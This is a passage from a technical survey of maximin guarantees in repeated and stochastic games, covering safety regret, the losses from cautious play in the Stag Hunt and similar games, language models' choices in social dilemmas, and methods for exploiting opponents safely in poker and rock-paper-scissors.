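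This argument fails if the opponent can change its column without lowering its own payoff. Suppose the agent's first row always gives 0, and its second row gives 0 or −1 depending on the opponent's column. The opponent can play the column that gives −1 in a fraction 1/√*T* of the rounds, too rarely for an agent with noisy payoffs to tell the rows apart reliably. The agent then keeps using the second row and loses about √*T* in total. If the agent can see the opponent's moves, another algorithm, Maximin-UCB, reduces the regret to order log *T* in this game too. Like the algorithm of Tossou and colleagues, it uses optimistic payoff estimates, but it picks the single row with the highest worst-case estimate.

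Logarithmic bounds matter mainly in very long games. In Chicken, the logarithmic bound is lower than the √*T* bound only after about 11 million rounds, given the constants in the proof, which Ito and colleagues did not try to make small. They also leave open how to get similar bounds against the true maximin value when the agent has to randomise. They know of such a result only for two-by-two games with a single equilibrium.

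### Games with several states

In a stochastic game, the agent must learn how its actions affect both its payoffs and later rounds. Most recent work divides the game into *K* episodes of *H* steps each. A policy specifies how the agent acts in each state at each step. Low external regret means earning nearly as much as the best fixed policy in hindsight, which can be impossible in practice in this setting.

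In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove a lower bound on regret against the best policy in hindsight, using a game that works like a combination lock. The agent makes *H* two-way choices and gets the high reward only if all of them are right. The correct combination stays the same in every episode, but the opponent scrambles the states at random, so the agent can learn only from whether it gets the reward at the end. The best policy in hindsight opens the lock every time, while the agent has to search through 2^*H* combinations, more than a billion if *H* is 30. Over *K* episodes, any algorithm's regret is at least of order √(2^*H* *K*) or *K*, whichever is smaller.

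An agent can secure the maximin value without searching for the combination. An opponent could change the combination in every episode, and then no policy would do better than guessing. The maximin value is therefore no more than an agent earns by guessing.

The problem can remain hard even when the agent sees the opponent's moves. Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, show that regret against the best fixed policy can grow exponentially with *H*, even if the opponent only picks at random from *H* policies that ignore the past. Such an opponent can imitate an environment with a hidden variable, which is known to be hard to learn. If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, the agent can achieve regret of order √*K* against policies that ignore the past, but no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve sublinear regret of this kind in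 general unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) had already shown a link between learning a best response to an opponent with memory and recovering a hidden pattern from noisy data, a task that computer scientists believe is hard.

The minimax value is easier to reach because Shapley's equation splits the problem into one small game per state. The agent only needs to play each game well, given the value of the states that may follow, and doesn't have to find a long sequence of actions that is rewarded only when completed.

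*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) gave an early efficient method. The agent sees the state, the payoffs it receives and the opponent's actions, and it knows the highest possible payoff. At first, it assumes that every pair of actions in every state earns this maximum and leads to an imaginary state where it earns the maximum forever. It computes the policy with the best worst-case payoff in this model and follows it for a fixed number of steps. Once the players have tried a pair of actions often enough in a state, the agent replaces its assumption about that pair in that state with what it has observed, and computes a new policy.

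In each stretch of play, the agent either earns close to the value or has a good chance of reaching a pair it doesn't yet know. There are finitely many such pairs, so the opponent can't keep the agent's payoff low for long without the agent learning the game. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the agent comes close to the value in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the game, the accuracy required and the time the best policy needs to reach its average payoff. For repeated games, which have one state, their method is faster than those of Baños (1968) and Megiddo (1980).

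Polynomial learning time can still be very long. With 10 states, a 10-step policy, payoffs between 0 and 1 and an error of 0.1, the algorithm's formula requires 64 billion trials of a pair before the agent treats it as known. Brafman and Tennenholtz also measure success by the value of the worst starting state, because an agent that doesn't know the game may make an irreversible mistake.

If the agent can't see the opponent's actions, it can't learn how they affect the next state, however much data it has. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by storing only one estimated value per state and step. In each state, the agent runs an algorithm similar to Exp3, treating its payoff plus the estimated value of the next state as its reward. Safety regret then grows as *K*^(2/3) over *K* episodes, so halving the shortfall per episode takes eight times as many episodes, compared with four times at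 a √*K* rate. The bound doesn't depend on how many actions the opponent has. It also covers general-sum games with several opponents, because an agent that sees only its own payoffs can treat all its opponents as one adversary.

*Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduced this regret to √*K* against an opponent with a fixed policy, but it is still *K*^(2/3) in the worst case. The difficulty is that the estimated values can be out of date. Suppose the agent loses nothing in a state in the first 990,000 episodes and 1 point in each of the last 10,000. An agent that relies on the running average would count only about 50 of those 10,000 points when deciding how to act in earlier states. Forgetting old data faster would help but make the estimates noisier.

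*Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, November 2026), by the same four researchers, solves this problem. Its algorithm keeps a large collection of candidate value tables and scores each one by how consistent its predictions are over whole episodes. Safety regret then grows as √*K* against every opponent, apart from logarithmic factors. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of states, and the bound on that number is about 10^37 for 10 states, 5 steps and 1,000 episodes. The result therefore shows that the agent's data are sufficient, but it does not give a practical algorithm.

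### Earning the value without a safe strategy

An agent with low safety regret has earned enough, but its current strategy may still be unsafe. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study this difference in a team of agents where an attacker secretly controls some members and can replace their planned actions. They compare the team's actual earnings with the value, as safety regret does. They also measure security regret, which is the value minus what the team's chosen policy would earn against the worst possible attack, added up over all episodes.

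Suppose an agent chooses between left and right and has earned 1 from both in every episode. One of the actions would also earn 1 against an attack the opponent has never used, while the other would earn 0. The maximin value is 1, so the agent's safety regret, which is based on its actual earnings, is zero, but it can't tell from what it has observed which action is safe. Sun and Wang prove that, for any algorithm, there is a game in which security regret averages at least 1/2 per episode while safety regret is exactly zero. This gap disappears if the opponent always uses the attack that is worst for the agent, because the agent can then judge how safe its policy is from its earnings. A designer who trains an agent against mild opponents and then freezes its strategy can't infer from the agent's earnings that the strategy would secure the maximin value against a harsher opponent.

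## How much does an agent lose by always playing the maximin strategy?

The maximin value is the minimum an agent should earn. An agent can earn at least that much without ever playing a maximin strategy, for example by cooperating with a tit-for-tat opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Meeting the benchmark therefore doesn't require the losses described below, which come from always playing the maximin strategy.

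Some learning algorithms, such as Littman's minimax-Q, always try to play the maximin strategy, apart from occasional exploration. In *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2014) consider this sensible if the agent cares about worst-case guarantees or believes that its opponent wants to minimise the agent's payoff. Most opponents in a general-sum game have a different goal.

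### Gains from cooperation

The Stag Hunt is a simple game in which playing cautiously can lower a player's payoff. Two hunters can catch a stag only by hunting it together, but each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag Hunt | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Hunting hare guarantees 3, and no strategy earns more against an opponent who always hunts hare, so the maximin value is 3. Two players who use their maximin strategies get 3 each, but they would get 4 each if both hunted stag. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose partner cooperates by hunting stag does best to hunt stag too.

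The table below shows how much two players lose when both play maximin strategies. In Chicken and the Battle of the Sexes, cooperating means taking turns getting the better outcome.

| Game | Maximin value | Each player's payoff if both play maximin | Each player's average if both cooperate | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **Chicken** | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
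| **Battle of the Sexes** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The loss is smallest in Chicken, where two maximin players both yield and earn twice their maximin value. In the Battle of the Sexes, each player goes to the other's favourite event two-thirds of the time, so they meet in only four out of nine rounds on average.

The loss also depends on the opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting is the best response to any opponent who ignores the agent's moves, so the agent loses only against opponents who would have returned its cooperation. In the Stag Hunt, the agent loses 1 per round even against a partner who hunts stag whatever the agent does.

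In a single Stag Hunt, caution may be reasonable. Hunting stag risks 3 points to gain 1, so it has the higher expected payoff only if the partner hunts stag with probability above 3/4. But over 1,000 rounds, one failed attempt lowers the agent's average by only 0.003, while a successful one can raise it by almost 1 if both players then keep hunting stag. Methods for seeking cooperation safely rely on tests like this, in which the possible loss is small, but an agent that always plays the maximin strategy never makes them.

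The maximin strategy looks much better when we compare it with an equilibrium. Tennenholtz studied two players who each send a message over one of two communication lines. A message is worth 1 on the fast line and, say, 0.8 on the slow one, but each loses half its value if the players choose the same line. The maximin strategy guarantees an average of 0.67, the same as the player would earn in the mixed equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that these two payoffs are equal in every two-by-two game without ties or dominated actions if the maximin strategy randomises. (One action dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better.) In a version of this game with many players, an agent can guarantee 8/9 of its equilibrium payoff. In a standard first-price auction, the fraction is 1/*e*, or about 37%.

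However, the mixed equilibrium is a low standard, because each sender would average 0.9 if the two took turns on the fast line. Tennenholtz acknowledges that a mediator could direct the players to a better result in repeated play, but leaves repeated games aside.

### Opponents who would have to hurt themselves

Playing the maximin strategy can also lower an agent's payoff unnecessarily when the players have nothing to negotiate. In the game below, the column player always earns one point more from Left than from Right.

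| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The row player's maximin strategy is Bottom, which guarantees 1. Playing Top with any positive probability would lower the guarantee, because Top earns 0 against Right. But a column player who wants a high payoff will choose Left. Against Left, Top earns 3 and Bottom earns 2, so the row player loses 1 per round by guarding against Right, a move that would lower the column player's own payoff.

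A row player who isn't sure its opponent is rational can weigh the two risks. Suppose the column player chooses Left with probability *r*. Top then earns 3*r* on average and Bottom earns 1 + *r*, so Top is better whenever *r* is more than 1/2. The maximin strategy is Bottom even when *r* is 0.99.

Repetition can make Right a useful threat, even though the column player has no reason to choose it in the stage game. Suppose the column player gets two extra points whenever the row player chooses Bottom. It still loses a point by choosing Right in any single round, but in the repeated game it can play Right after every Top and Left after every Bottom. A row player who always chooses Top will then average 0 in the long run, and one who always chooses Bottom will average 2. If the row player responds by always choosing Bottom, the column player earns 4 per round, compared with 2 if the row player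 always chose Top and the column player never punished it.

### Guarantees against rational opponents

An agent can ask for a guarantee against some opponents instead of all of them. If *S* is a set of opponent strategies, the best guarantee against that set is

$$v_S = \max_{\pi_1}\ \min_{\pi_2 \in S}\ V_1(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;\ge\; v_1.$$

Taking the minimum over fewer opponents can raise the guarantee but never lower it. In a single round of the game above, excluding Right raises the guarantee from 1 to 3. But the agent may then earn less than its maximin value against an opponent outside *S*. In this game, Top earns 0 if the column player chooses Right.

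Tennenholtz, in *Rational Competitive Analysis*, restricts opponents in this way, but judges the agent by its external regret instead of its payoff. A competitive strategy minimizes the agent's largest possible regret. A rationally competitive strategy minimizes the largest regret against undominated opponent strategies. In the game above, Top has a regret of 1 against Right, and Bottom has a regret of 1 against Left, so they tie under the first criterion. Right is dominated, so it doesn't count under the second criterion, and Top is the better choice because it then has no regret.

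Tennenholtz applies the idea to auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid, and the bidders know each other's valuations. Suppose the item is worth 80 to the agent and at most 20 to anyone else. If the others might bid anything, the agent minimises its largest regret by bidding about 40. It may then pay nearly 40 more than necessary, or lose to a slightly higher bid and miss a profit of nearly 40. But bidding one's full valuation or more is a dominated strategy, so rational rivals bid at most 19. The agent can bid 20 and be sure of winning, with a regret of at most 18. (Tennenholtz's printed formula gives 9, but the bid of about 10 that it implies could lose to a bid of 19.)

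In repeated games, considering only an opponent's rational moves may achieve almost nothing. Tennenholtz studies two-player games with distinct, non-negative payoffs in which each player's highest payoff is at least twice its second highest. In these games, an agent can be rationally competitive by using the ordinary competitive strategy in every round except the last, and considering only rational moves in the last round. This works because an opponent may accept a bad result now if it believes that the agent will reward it later, so any action can be part of an undominated strategy as long as there is a later round. The same effect appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although that game doesn't meet the condition on payoffs. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating gives up a point in each round but still makes sense because tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round.

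Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, make a stronger assumption about opponents. The agent has a finite list of payoff functions that its opponent might have, with a probability for each. It commits to a learning algorithm, and the opponent, who knows the algorithm, plays the sequence of moves that maximises its own total payoff. The agent may aim to maximise either its expected payoff over the list or its payoff against the worst opponent on it.

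The opponent cares only about the results it can bring about, so we can treat each learning algorithm as a menu of those results instead of searching through all algorithms, which would be hopeless. Each item on the menu gives the long-run frequency with which the players reach each cell of the payoff table, and the opponent picks the item it likes best. The agent can't offer only its own favourite item, because the opponent chooses one of the two actions in every round. For every mixed strategy the opponent might use, the menu must contain the result of some reply by the agent.

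The agent then has to decide how much to protect itself against opponents who aren't on the list. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show how to find, in polynomial time, the best algorithm among those with low external regret against every opponent. This algorithm offers each type of opponent a particular outcome, and switches to a standard low-regret algorithm if the opponent deviates. Since low external regret secures the maximin value, the agent keeps its guarantee even if the list is wrong. In the game with Top and Bottom, the agent loses nothing in the long run by requiring low external regret, because it plays Top against a rational opponent and can switch to Bottom if the opponent keeps choosing Right. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, the agent gives up the gains from cooperation.

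Without the regret requirement, the agent could cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the optimisation would no longer protect it from opponents outside the list. The calculation is also harder. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' method for maximising the expected payoff takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible opponents or the number of cells in the table, whichever is smaller. For the worst opponent on the list, they found an efficient algorithm that approaches the best possible guarantee without calculating its value.

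An agent can also lose a lot by ignoring its opponent's aims. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite a 2018 result showing that the seller in a repeated auction can take a bidder's entire gain if the bidder uses certain low-regret algorithms. A bidder left with no profit still earns its maximin value, because zero profit is the most it could have guaranteed.

### The Price of Paranoia

Learning agents can also end up playing the maximin strategy when nobody designed them to. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, study how this happens in the Stag Hunt. Let *r*_c be the payoff for a joint hunt, *r*_h the payoff for hare, *r*_s the payoff for hunting stag alone, and Δ = *r*_c − *r*_s. If the partner hunts stag with probability *q*, hunting stag earns *r*_s + *q*Δ on average. The agent therefore prefers stag if *q* is above

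$$p^* = \frac{r_h - r_s}{\Delta},$$

which is 3/4 in the game above.

Two learners who hunt stag together still try hare occasionally to explore. Each time one does, stag looks worse to the other, who then hunts it less often. If the partner's probability of hunting stag falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the agent's expected payoff from stag falls from 3.2 to 2.8, which is less than hare would pay. The agent then learns to hunt hare, which gives its partner a reason to do the same. Ganguly and colleagues estimate that a learner slightly above the threshold loses its margin exponentially fast and does not recover once below it. In their formula, the margin approaches zero but never reaches it, so a learner needs some bad luck to fall below the threshold.

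They measure the damage by the players' total payoff, which is 2*r*_c under mutual cooperation and 2*r*_h under mutual maximin play. In its simplest form, the Price of Paranoia is the first total divided by the second, and the Cooperation Window is the difference between them. Cooperation efficiency is the fraction of this window that two agents gain. In the game above, the Price of Paranoia is 8/6, or about 1.33, the window is 2, and a pair that earns 7 in total has an efficiency of 1/2. Efficiency is the most useful measure for comparing games because it doesn't depend on the payoff scale. Adding 10 to every payoff would lower the Price of Paranoia to 1.08 without changing the players' choices.

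The Price of Paranoia is named after the Price of Anarchy, which divides the best total payoff by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt the two ratios are equal, because mutual hare is both the maximin outcome and the worst equilibrium. In Chicken, the Price of Paranoia is 5/4 and the Price of Anarchy is 15/8, so two maximin players get a higher total than two players in the worst equilibrium.

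A designer might respond to an unreliable partner by making the agent risk-averse. Ganguly and colleagues show that this makes cooperation harder. They use a risk measure called Entropic Value-at-Risk, which they approximate by subtracting β times the payoff's standard deviation from its average. Hare always pays the same, so it incurs no penalty. The payoff from stag has a standard deviation of Δ√(*q*(1 − *q*)), so the agent is indifferent when

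$$r_s + q\Delta - \beta\Delta\sqrt{q(1-q)} = r_h.$$

Dividing by Δ and rearranging gives

$$q = p^* + \beta\sqrt{q(1-q)} \;\approx\; p^* + \beta\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)},$$

where the approximation is for small β. The added term is positive, so a risk-averse agent needs more trust in its partner before it will hunt stag. The paper's printed formula also divides this term by Δ, which can't be right, because multiplying every payoff by 10 would then change how much trust the agent needs. The error doesn't affect the direction of the result, but it matters for the size. With β = 0.5, the exact threshold in the game above rises from 0.75 to 0.90, whereas the printed formula gives 0.80. As β grows, the threshold approaches 1, and the agent behaves more and more like a maximin player, who hunts hare unless it is certain of its partner.

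The penalty applies to variation in the payoff from a single round. If the partner hunts stag with a fixed probability, the agent's average payoff over thousands of rounds hardly varies. An agent that penalised variation in its long-run average would therefore need only slightly more trust in the partner than a risk-neutral agent would. It could still misjudge the partner's probability of hunting stag.

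Ganguly and colleagues propose changing how the agent learns rather than the payoffs. When the partner is hard to predict, their algorithm, RATTL, learns less from rounds in which the agent hunted stag. With β = 1, it shrinks these updates by at most a fifth. They state that this lowers the threshold by β*p*\*(1 − *p*\*)/Δ, but solving their condition gives that amount multiplied by *b* − *r*_h, where *b* is the agent's recent average payoff. The change therefore makes cooperation easier for an agent that has recently averaged more than the hare payoff, and harder for one that has averaged less.

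In the main experiment, agents trained for 3,000 episodes against an opponent that drew a new random mixed strategy at every step. An agent with β = 1 learned to cooperate stably, and its welfare score was 2.88 times the maximin level. An ordinary learner hunted stag about 63% of the time and scored 2.51. An agent with β = −1, which amplifies the updates instead of shrinking them, settled on hunting hare and scored 1.27. In further tests with extra noise in the opponent's strategy, the β = 1 agent hunted stag more than 92% of the time, the ordinary learner about 75% and the β = −1 agent about 10%.

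These results are hard to interpret because the opponent does not respond to the agent. If the opponent's random strategies favour neither action, it hunts stag about half the time. The paper lists Stag Hunt payoffs of 5 for a joint hunt, 2 for hare and −5 for hunting stag alone. With these payoffs, an agent would average 0 by hunting stag and 2 by hunting hare, so the cooperative agent would earn less than its maximin value of 2. The reported scores also exceed 2.5, the payoff for a joint hunt divided by the payoff when both hunt hare, so the experiments may have used other payoffs or another baseline.

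Another experiment compared attitudes to risk over 200 episodes. With 40% noise in the partner's behaviour, risk-averse agents ended up hunting stag only about half the time, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90%, which agrees with the threshold result. But the agents labelled risk-averse here had β = 1 or 2, whereas in the main experiment the agents with β = 1 were labelled risk-seeking and cooperated most. So the algebra is better evidence than the experiments that risk aversion makes cooperation harder.

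### Language models in social dilemmas

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how six language models play games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points, gave the actions neutral labels, and let it choose a probability for each action.

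When the models played only once, nearly all of them defected, usually 100% of the time, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o was the exception and cooperated about half the time, though less in a three-player game about contributing to a common fund. On a scale where 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 across four games.

Defection is the maximin action in all four games, but a player can also defect without reasoning about the worst case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the common-fund game, defection earns more than cooperation whatever the others do, so a player who maximises its expected payoff will defect even if it is sure that everyone else will cooperate. In the other two games, maximin and payoff maximisation also lead to the same action, though it takes more steps of reasoning to see why. In the Traveler's Dilemma,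 for example, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 extra and the other loses 2. Naming 2 guarantees a payoff of 2, and rational players also end up naming 2 if each tries to undercut the other.

Tewolde and colleagues quote one explanation that Gemini 3 Flash gave for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The model wrote its expected payoff as 1 + 2*q* − *p*, where *p* is its probability of cooperating and *q* is the other player's. Its answer was that *p* should be 0, since it could not control *q*. This argument works for every *q* and doesn't assume a hostile opponent.

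The models' behaviour in repeated games is better evidence that they weren't simply playing maximin. They averaged 1.77 points per round in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with an 80% chance of another round each time. Mutual cooperation was worth 2 points and mutual defection 1, so two agents that always played maximin would have defected every round and averaged 1.

A single Stag Hunt is a better test of worst-case reasoning, because hare is the maximin action but not a dominant one. The models averaged 3.67 points, compared with 5 when both players choose stag, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose stag. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The average then rose to 5, so at least some models reliably chose stag with each other. Choosing hare doesn't prove that a model was considering the worst case, because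 it may have doubted that its partner would choose stag. Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling the model that its partner chooses stag 95% of the time, since a maximin player would still choose hare.

Instructions also affect how cautiously a model plays. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents based on Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. In the two-player version, each player values the whole resource at 2, receives a share proportional to its bid, and pays its bid. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5 and each earns 0.5, but if both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9.

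Agents told to maximise their profit in the current round settled on the equilibrium. They came close to the best joint result when the prompt covered ten rounds, pointed out that lower bids would benefit everyone, and suggested how to signal cooperation and punish high bids. When the prompt covered many rounds but left out such advice, the agents changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on how they started.

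The maximin value of this bidding game is 0, because the agent cannot profit against an opponent who bids 2. That opponent would pay as much as the whole resource is worth to it. An agent that always played the maximin strategy would still bid nothing and earn nothing, even against an opponent willing to share the resource at a low price.

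## How can an agent try to cooperate and keep its guarantee?

An agent can offer to cooperate and still secure its maximin value in the long run, because a limited number of failed offers hardly affects its average payoff over a long game. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates until the opponent first defects, and defects in every round after that. It earns 3 in each round before the first defection, 0 in the round of that defection, and at least 1 in every later round. Its payoff is below the maximin value of 1 in at most one round, so it averages at least 1 − 1/*T* over *T* rounds. Against tit-for-tat, the same agent averages 3.

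The agent ends up below the maximin value only if the opponent defects in the first round. One round of mutual cooperation earns two points more than the maximin value, which is more than the agent loses if the opponent defects later.

### The price of a trial

This agent never forgives, so one accidental defection ends cooperation for good. It can afford to be more patient. Let *c* be the most that a trial round can cost, which is the maximin value minus the agent's lowest payoff. If the agent spends *n*(*T*) of the first *T* rounds on trials and plays its maximin strategy in the others, its expected average is at least

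$$v - c\,\frac{n(T)}{T}.$$

The long-run guarantee holds as long as the number of offers to cooperate grows more slowly than the number of rounds. For example, the agent can make offers in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. It never stops making them, so an opponent who becomes cooperative very late still has a chance to respond.

If payoffs are discounted, the cost of an early trial does not average away, so the trial is cheap only for a patient player.

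Isolated offers may also be too short to change the opponent's behaviour. Suppose the partner in the Stag Hunt uses fictitious play, and the agent has hunted hare for the first 100 rounds. The partner will hunt stag only when the agent has done so in more than three-quarters of all rounds, so the agent has to hunt stag alone about 300 times in a row. It loses about 900 points by doing this and needs another 900 rounds of joint hunting to recover them, because a joint hunt earns only one point more than hare. The agent loses far fewer points with a partner like this if it tries early. If it had waited 10,000 rounds, it would need about 30,000 rounds of hunting alone.

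### Staking only what has been gained

An agent can ensure that its total payoff never falls below the maximin value times the number of rounds played. It tracks a balance that starts at zero, and after every round it adds its payoff and subtracts the maximin value. It takes a risk only when the balance is at least as large as the possible loss.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this rule can prevent cooperation. Cooperating first risks a point that the agent doesn't have, so two copies of the agent defect forever. Against tit-for-tat, the agent defects in round one and gains three points over its maximin value. It then has enough to risk cooperating in round two, while tit-for-tat retaliates, and both can cooperate from round three. The agent earns 4 in the first two rounds instead of the 6 it would get from mutual cooperation. Against an opponent who never forgives, the opening defection rules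 out cooperation. A starting balance of one point would let the agent open by cooperating with all three opponents.

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, give the agent a small balance of this kind and keep topping it up. Their algorithm, Safe Policy Selection, can be combined with any program that predicts the opponent's moves. They call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is at least *v* − ε against every action. In round *t*, the agent considers all strategies that are safe for its current balance ε*ₜ*, and plays the one that the prediction favours most. If the agent's mixed strategy was π*ₜ* and the opponent chose *b*ₜ, the new balance is

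$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + f(t+1) + V(\pi_t, b_t) - v,$$

where *V*(π*ₜ*, *b*ₜ) is the expected payoff of the agent's mixed strategy against that action. The top-up *f* is always positive, but its average over the game shrinks to zero. McCracken and Bowling used β/*t*, where β is the difference between the maximin value and the lowest payoff in the table.

The agent's expected loss in any round can't exceed its balance, so the balance is always positive after the next top-up. The balance is the sum of all top-ups and all expected gains and losses, so the expected net loss can't exceed the total of the top-ups. In rock-paper-scissors, β is 1, and the top-ups over 1,000 rounds add up to about 7.5 points. The agent's expected average payoff per round is therefore at least about −0.0075, compared with a maximin value of 0.

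Suppose the balance is 0.3 and the agent expects its opponent to play rock. The best 0.3-safe strategy plays paper with probability 0.63, rock with 0.33 and scissors with 0.03. On average, it earns 0.6 if the prediction is right and loses 0.3 if it is wrong. A correct prediction increases the balance, which lets the agent follow the next prediction more closely.

McCracken and Bowling tested Safe Policy Selection with 24 prediction programs from an international rock-paper-scissors competition. Each program played 1,000 rounds against every other program and against a player who chose at random, and they repeated the tournament 50 times. They then added the algorithm to one program at a time.

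| Program | Original total | With Safe Policy Selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Iocaine Powder (ranked 1st)** | 4,123 | 4,116 |
| **RussRocker4 (11th)** | 1,583 | 2,731 |
| **Knucklehead (24th)** | −5,810 | 154 |
| **Peterbot (25th)** | −19,674 | 101 |

Fifteen programs improved significantly, and none became significantly worse. The random player, which uses the maximin strategy, came 20th of 25 with a total close to zero. The strongest programs had little to gain, because they already predicted most of their opponents well.

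The researchers also tried using Hedge to choose between the random strategy and the program's recommendation. It raised the scores of weak programs too, but significantly lowered the scores of five stronger ones. Over 1,000 rounds, the bound on Hedge's expected loss is about 37 points, compared with 7.5 for Safe Policy Selection. Unlike Safe Policy Selection, however, Hedge also guarantees a payoff close to what the prediction program would have earned against the same moves.

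### Why luck doesn't count

Safe Policy Selection credits the agent with its expected payoff against the opponent's move, even if the agent happened to earn more, because staking lucky winnings would break the guarantee. Suppose an agent in Matching Pennies tosses a fair coin in round one. If it wins, it stakes the point by showing heads in round two, and if it loses, it tosses the coin again. An opponent who knows this plan shows tails in round two. Half the time, the agent wins a point and then loses it. The other half, it loses a point and then breaks even on average. Its expected total is therefore −1/2, even though it only staked a point it had won.

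The agent gains from an opponent's mistake whatever its own random draw. Suppose the opponent in Matching Pennies can also pass, which always gives the agent 1 point. If the opponent passes in round one, the agent can risk that point in round two, and its total after two rounds can't be below zero.

Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm call such mistakes gifts. An opponent's strategy is a gift if the agent has an equilibrium strategy that earns more than the value of the game against it. According to Jeary and Turrini's *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023), Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no algorithm could exploit an opponent without risking that value. Their *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) disproved this for games in which gifts are possible, and presented algorithms whose expected payoff never falls below the value.

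One of the algorithms plays an equilibrium strategy until the agent has received enough gifts to cover the full risk of a best response to the predicted opponent, then switches to that best response. Another, Risk What You've Won in Expectation, plays the best strategy in every round whose worst-case loss the account can cover.

In poker, the agent sees only what the opponent did with the cards it was dealt, and can't tell what it would have done with others. The agent therefore assumes that the opponent would have played as harmfully as possible in every situation that didn't arise, and counts only the gifts that remain under this assumption. The agent also needs an exact equilibrium strategy, which is infeasible to compute in large games such as two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10^161 decision points. Jeary and Turrini adapt the algorithms so that an agent with an approximate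 equilibrium strategy can use that strategy's worst-case payoff as the floor.

There are no gifts in ordinary Matching Pennies or rock-paper-scissors, because the maximin strategy earns exactly the value against every opponent. Under the strict rule, an agent playing Matching Pennies has to toss a fair coin forever, even against someone who always shows heads. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) shows that within a round of this game, the agent can gain from a correct prediction only by risking an equal loss from a wrong one. If it expects heads, for example, it can show heads with probability (1 + λ)/2, which earns λ if the prediction is right and loses λ if it is wrong. Over many rounds, the agent can gain much more if it is allowed to risk a small loss. *Best of Both Worlds* (2025) proves that an agent in a repeated zero-sum game can exploit weak opponents with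 almost no expected risk by combining minimax play with a low-regret algorithm.

### Exploring within a fixed allowance

An agent may have to take risks just to find out how its opponent plays. In *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, Guo (2026) studies this problem in poker, where a player who folds doesn't show its cards. Two opponents may fold equally often, one mostly with weak hands and the other too often with strong ones. The agent should play differently against them, but if it only watches hands where both players show their cards, it can't tell the two opponents apart, however long it watches.

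Guo's agent starts with a strategy that guarantees some payoff *v*_ref. Every strategy it uses, including those for gathering information, must guarantee at least *v*_ref − ρ, where ρ is a fixed allowance. Because each strategy meets this guarantee on its own, the agent can choose among them in any way and on any evidence. The guarantee holds against opponents who adapt, but learning from the data requires an opponent with a fixed strategy.

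To learn what an opponent does with particular cards, the agent has to reach the relevant decision and keep the hand going until the cards are shown. Guo calculates how often the agent can reach each decision within its allowance. A larger allowance lets the agent reach the decision more often, but with diminishing returns. For a decision that the starting strategy never reaches, halving a small allowance doubles the number of hands the agent needs.

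Guo tested the method over a million hands of a simplified poker endgame, with an allowance of 0.5 chips per hand. Against an opponent who folded too often in the last betting round, the agent could guarantee a gain of 0.485 chips per hand from its data with passive observation and 0.692 with active exploration. Its true gain was 0.810, close to the maximum of 0.828 under the allowance. Against an equilibrium opponent, the agent found nothing to exploit and kept its starting strategy.

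The allowance was large for this game, where each player puts in one chip at the start. It lowered the guarantee from −0.04 to −0.54 chips per hand. Unlike the losses under Safe Policy Selection, this shortfall doesn't have to shrink over time, so the agent could lose half a chip per hand to an opponent who kept finding the reply that was worst for it. With an allowance of 0.1, the guaranteed gain was 0.271 instead of 0.174. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes a related approach in which the agent calculates each candidate strategy's exact worst case before using it.

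Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms and Guo's are for zero-sum games, but the accounting also works in general-sum games because it uses only the agent's own payoffs. The usual way of deciding how to use the account works less well there. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best response to any prediction that ignores the agent's influence is to defect. An agent that treats the opponent's cooperation as a mistake to exploit may also end that cooperation. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini extend the trade-off to general-sum games by basing how much the agent risks on its confidence in its prediction and a safety margin. To gain from cooperation, however, an agent also needs a way to influence what the opponent does next.

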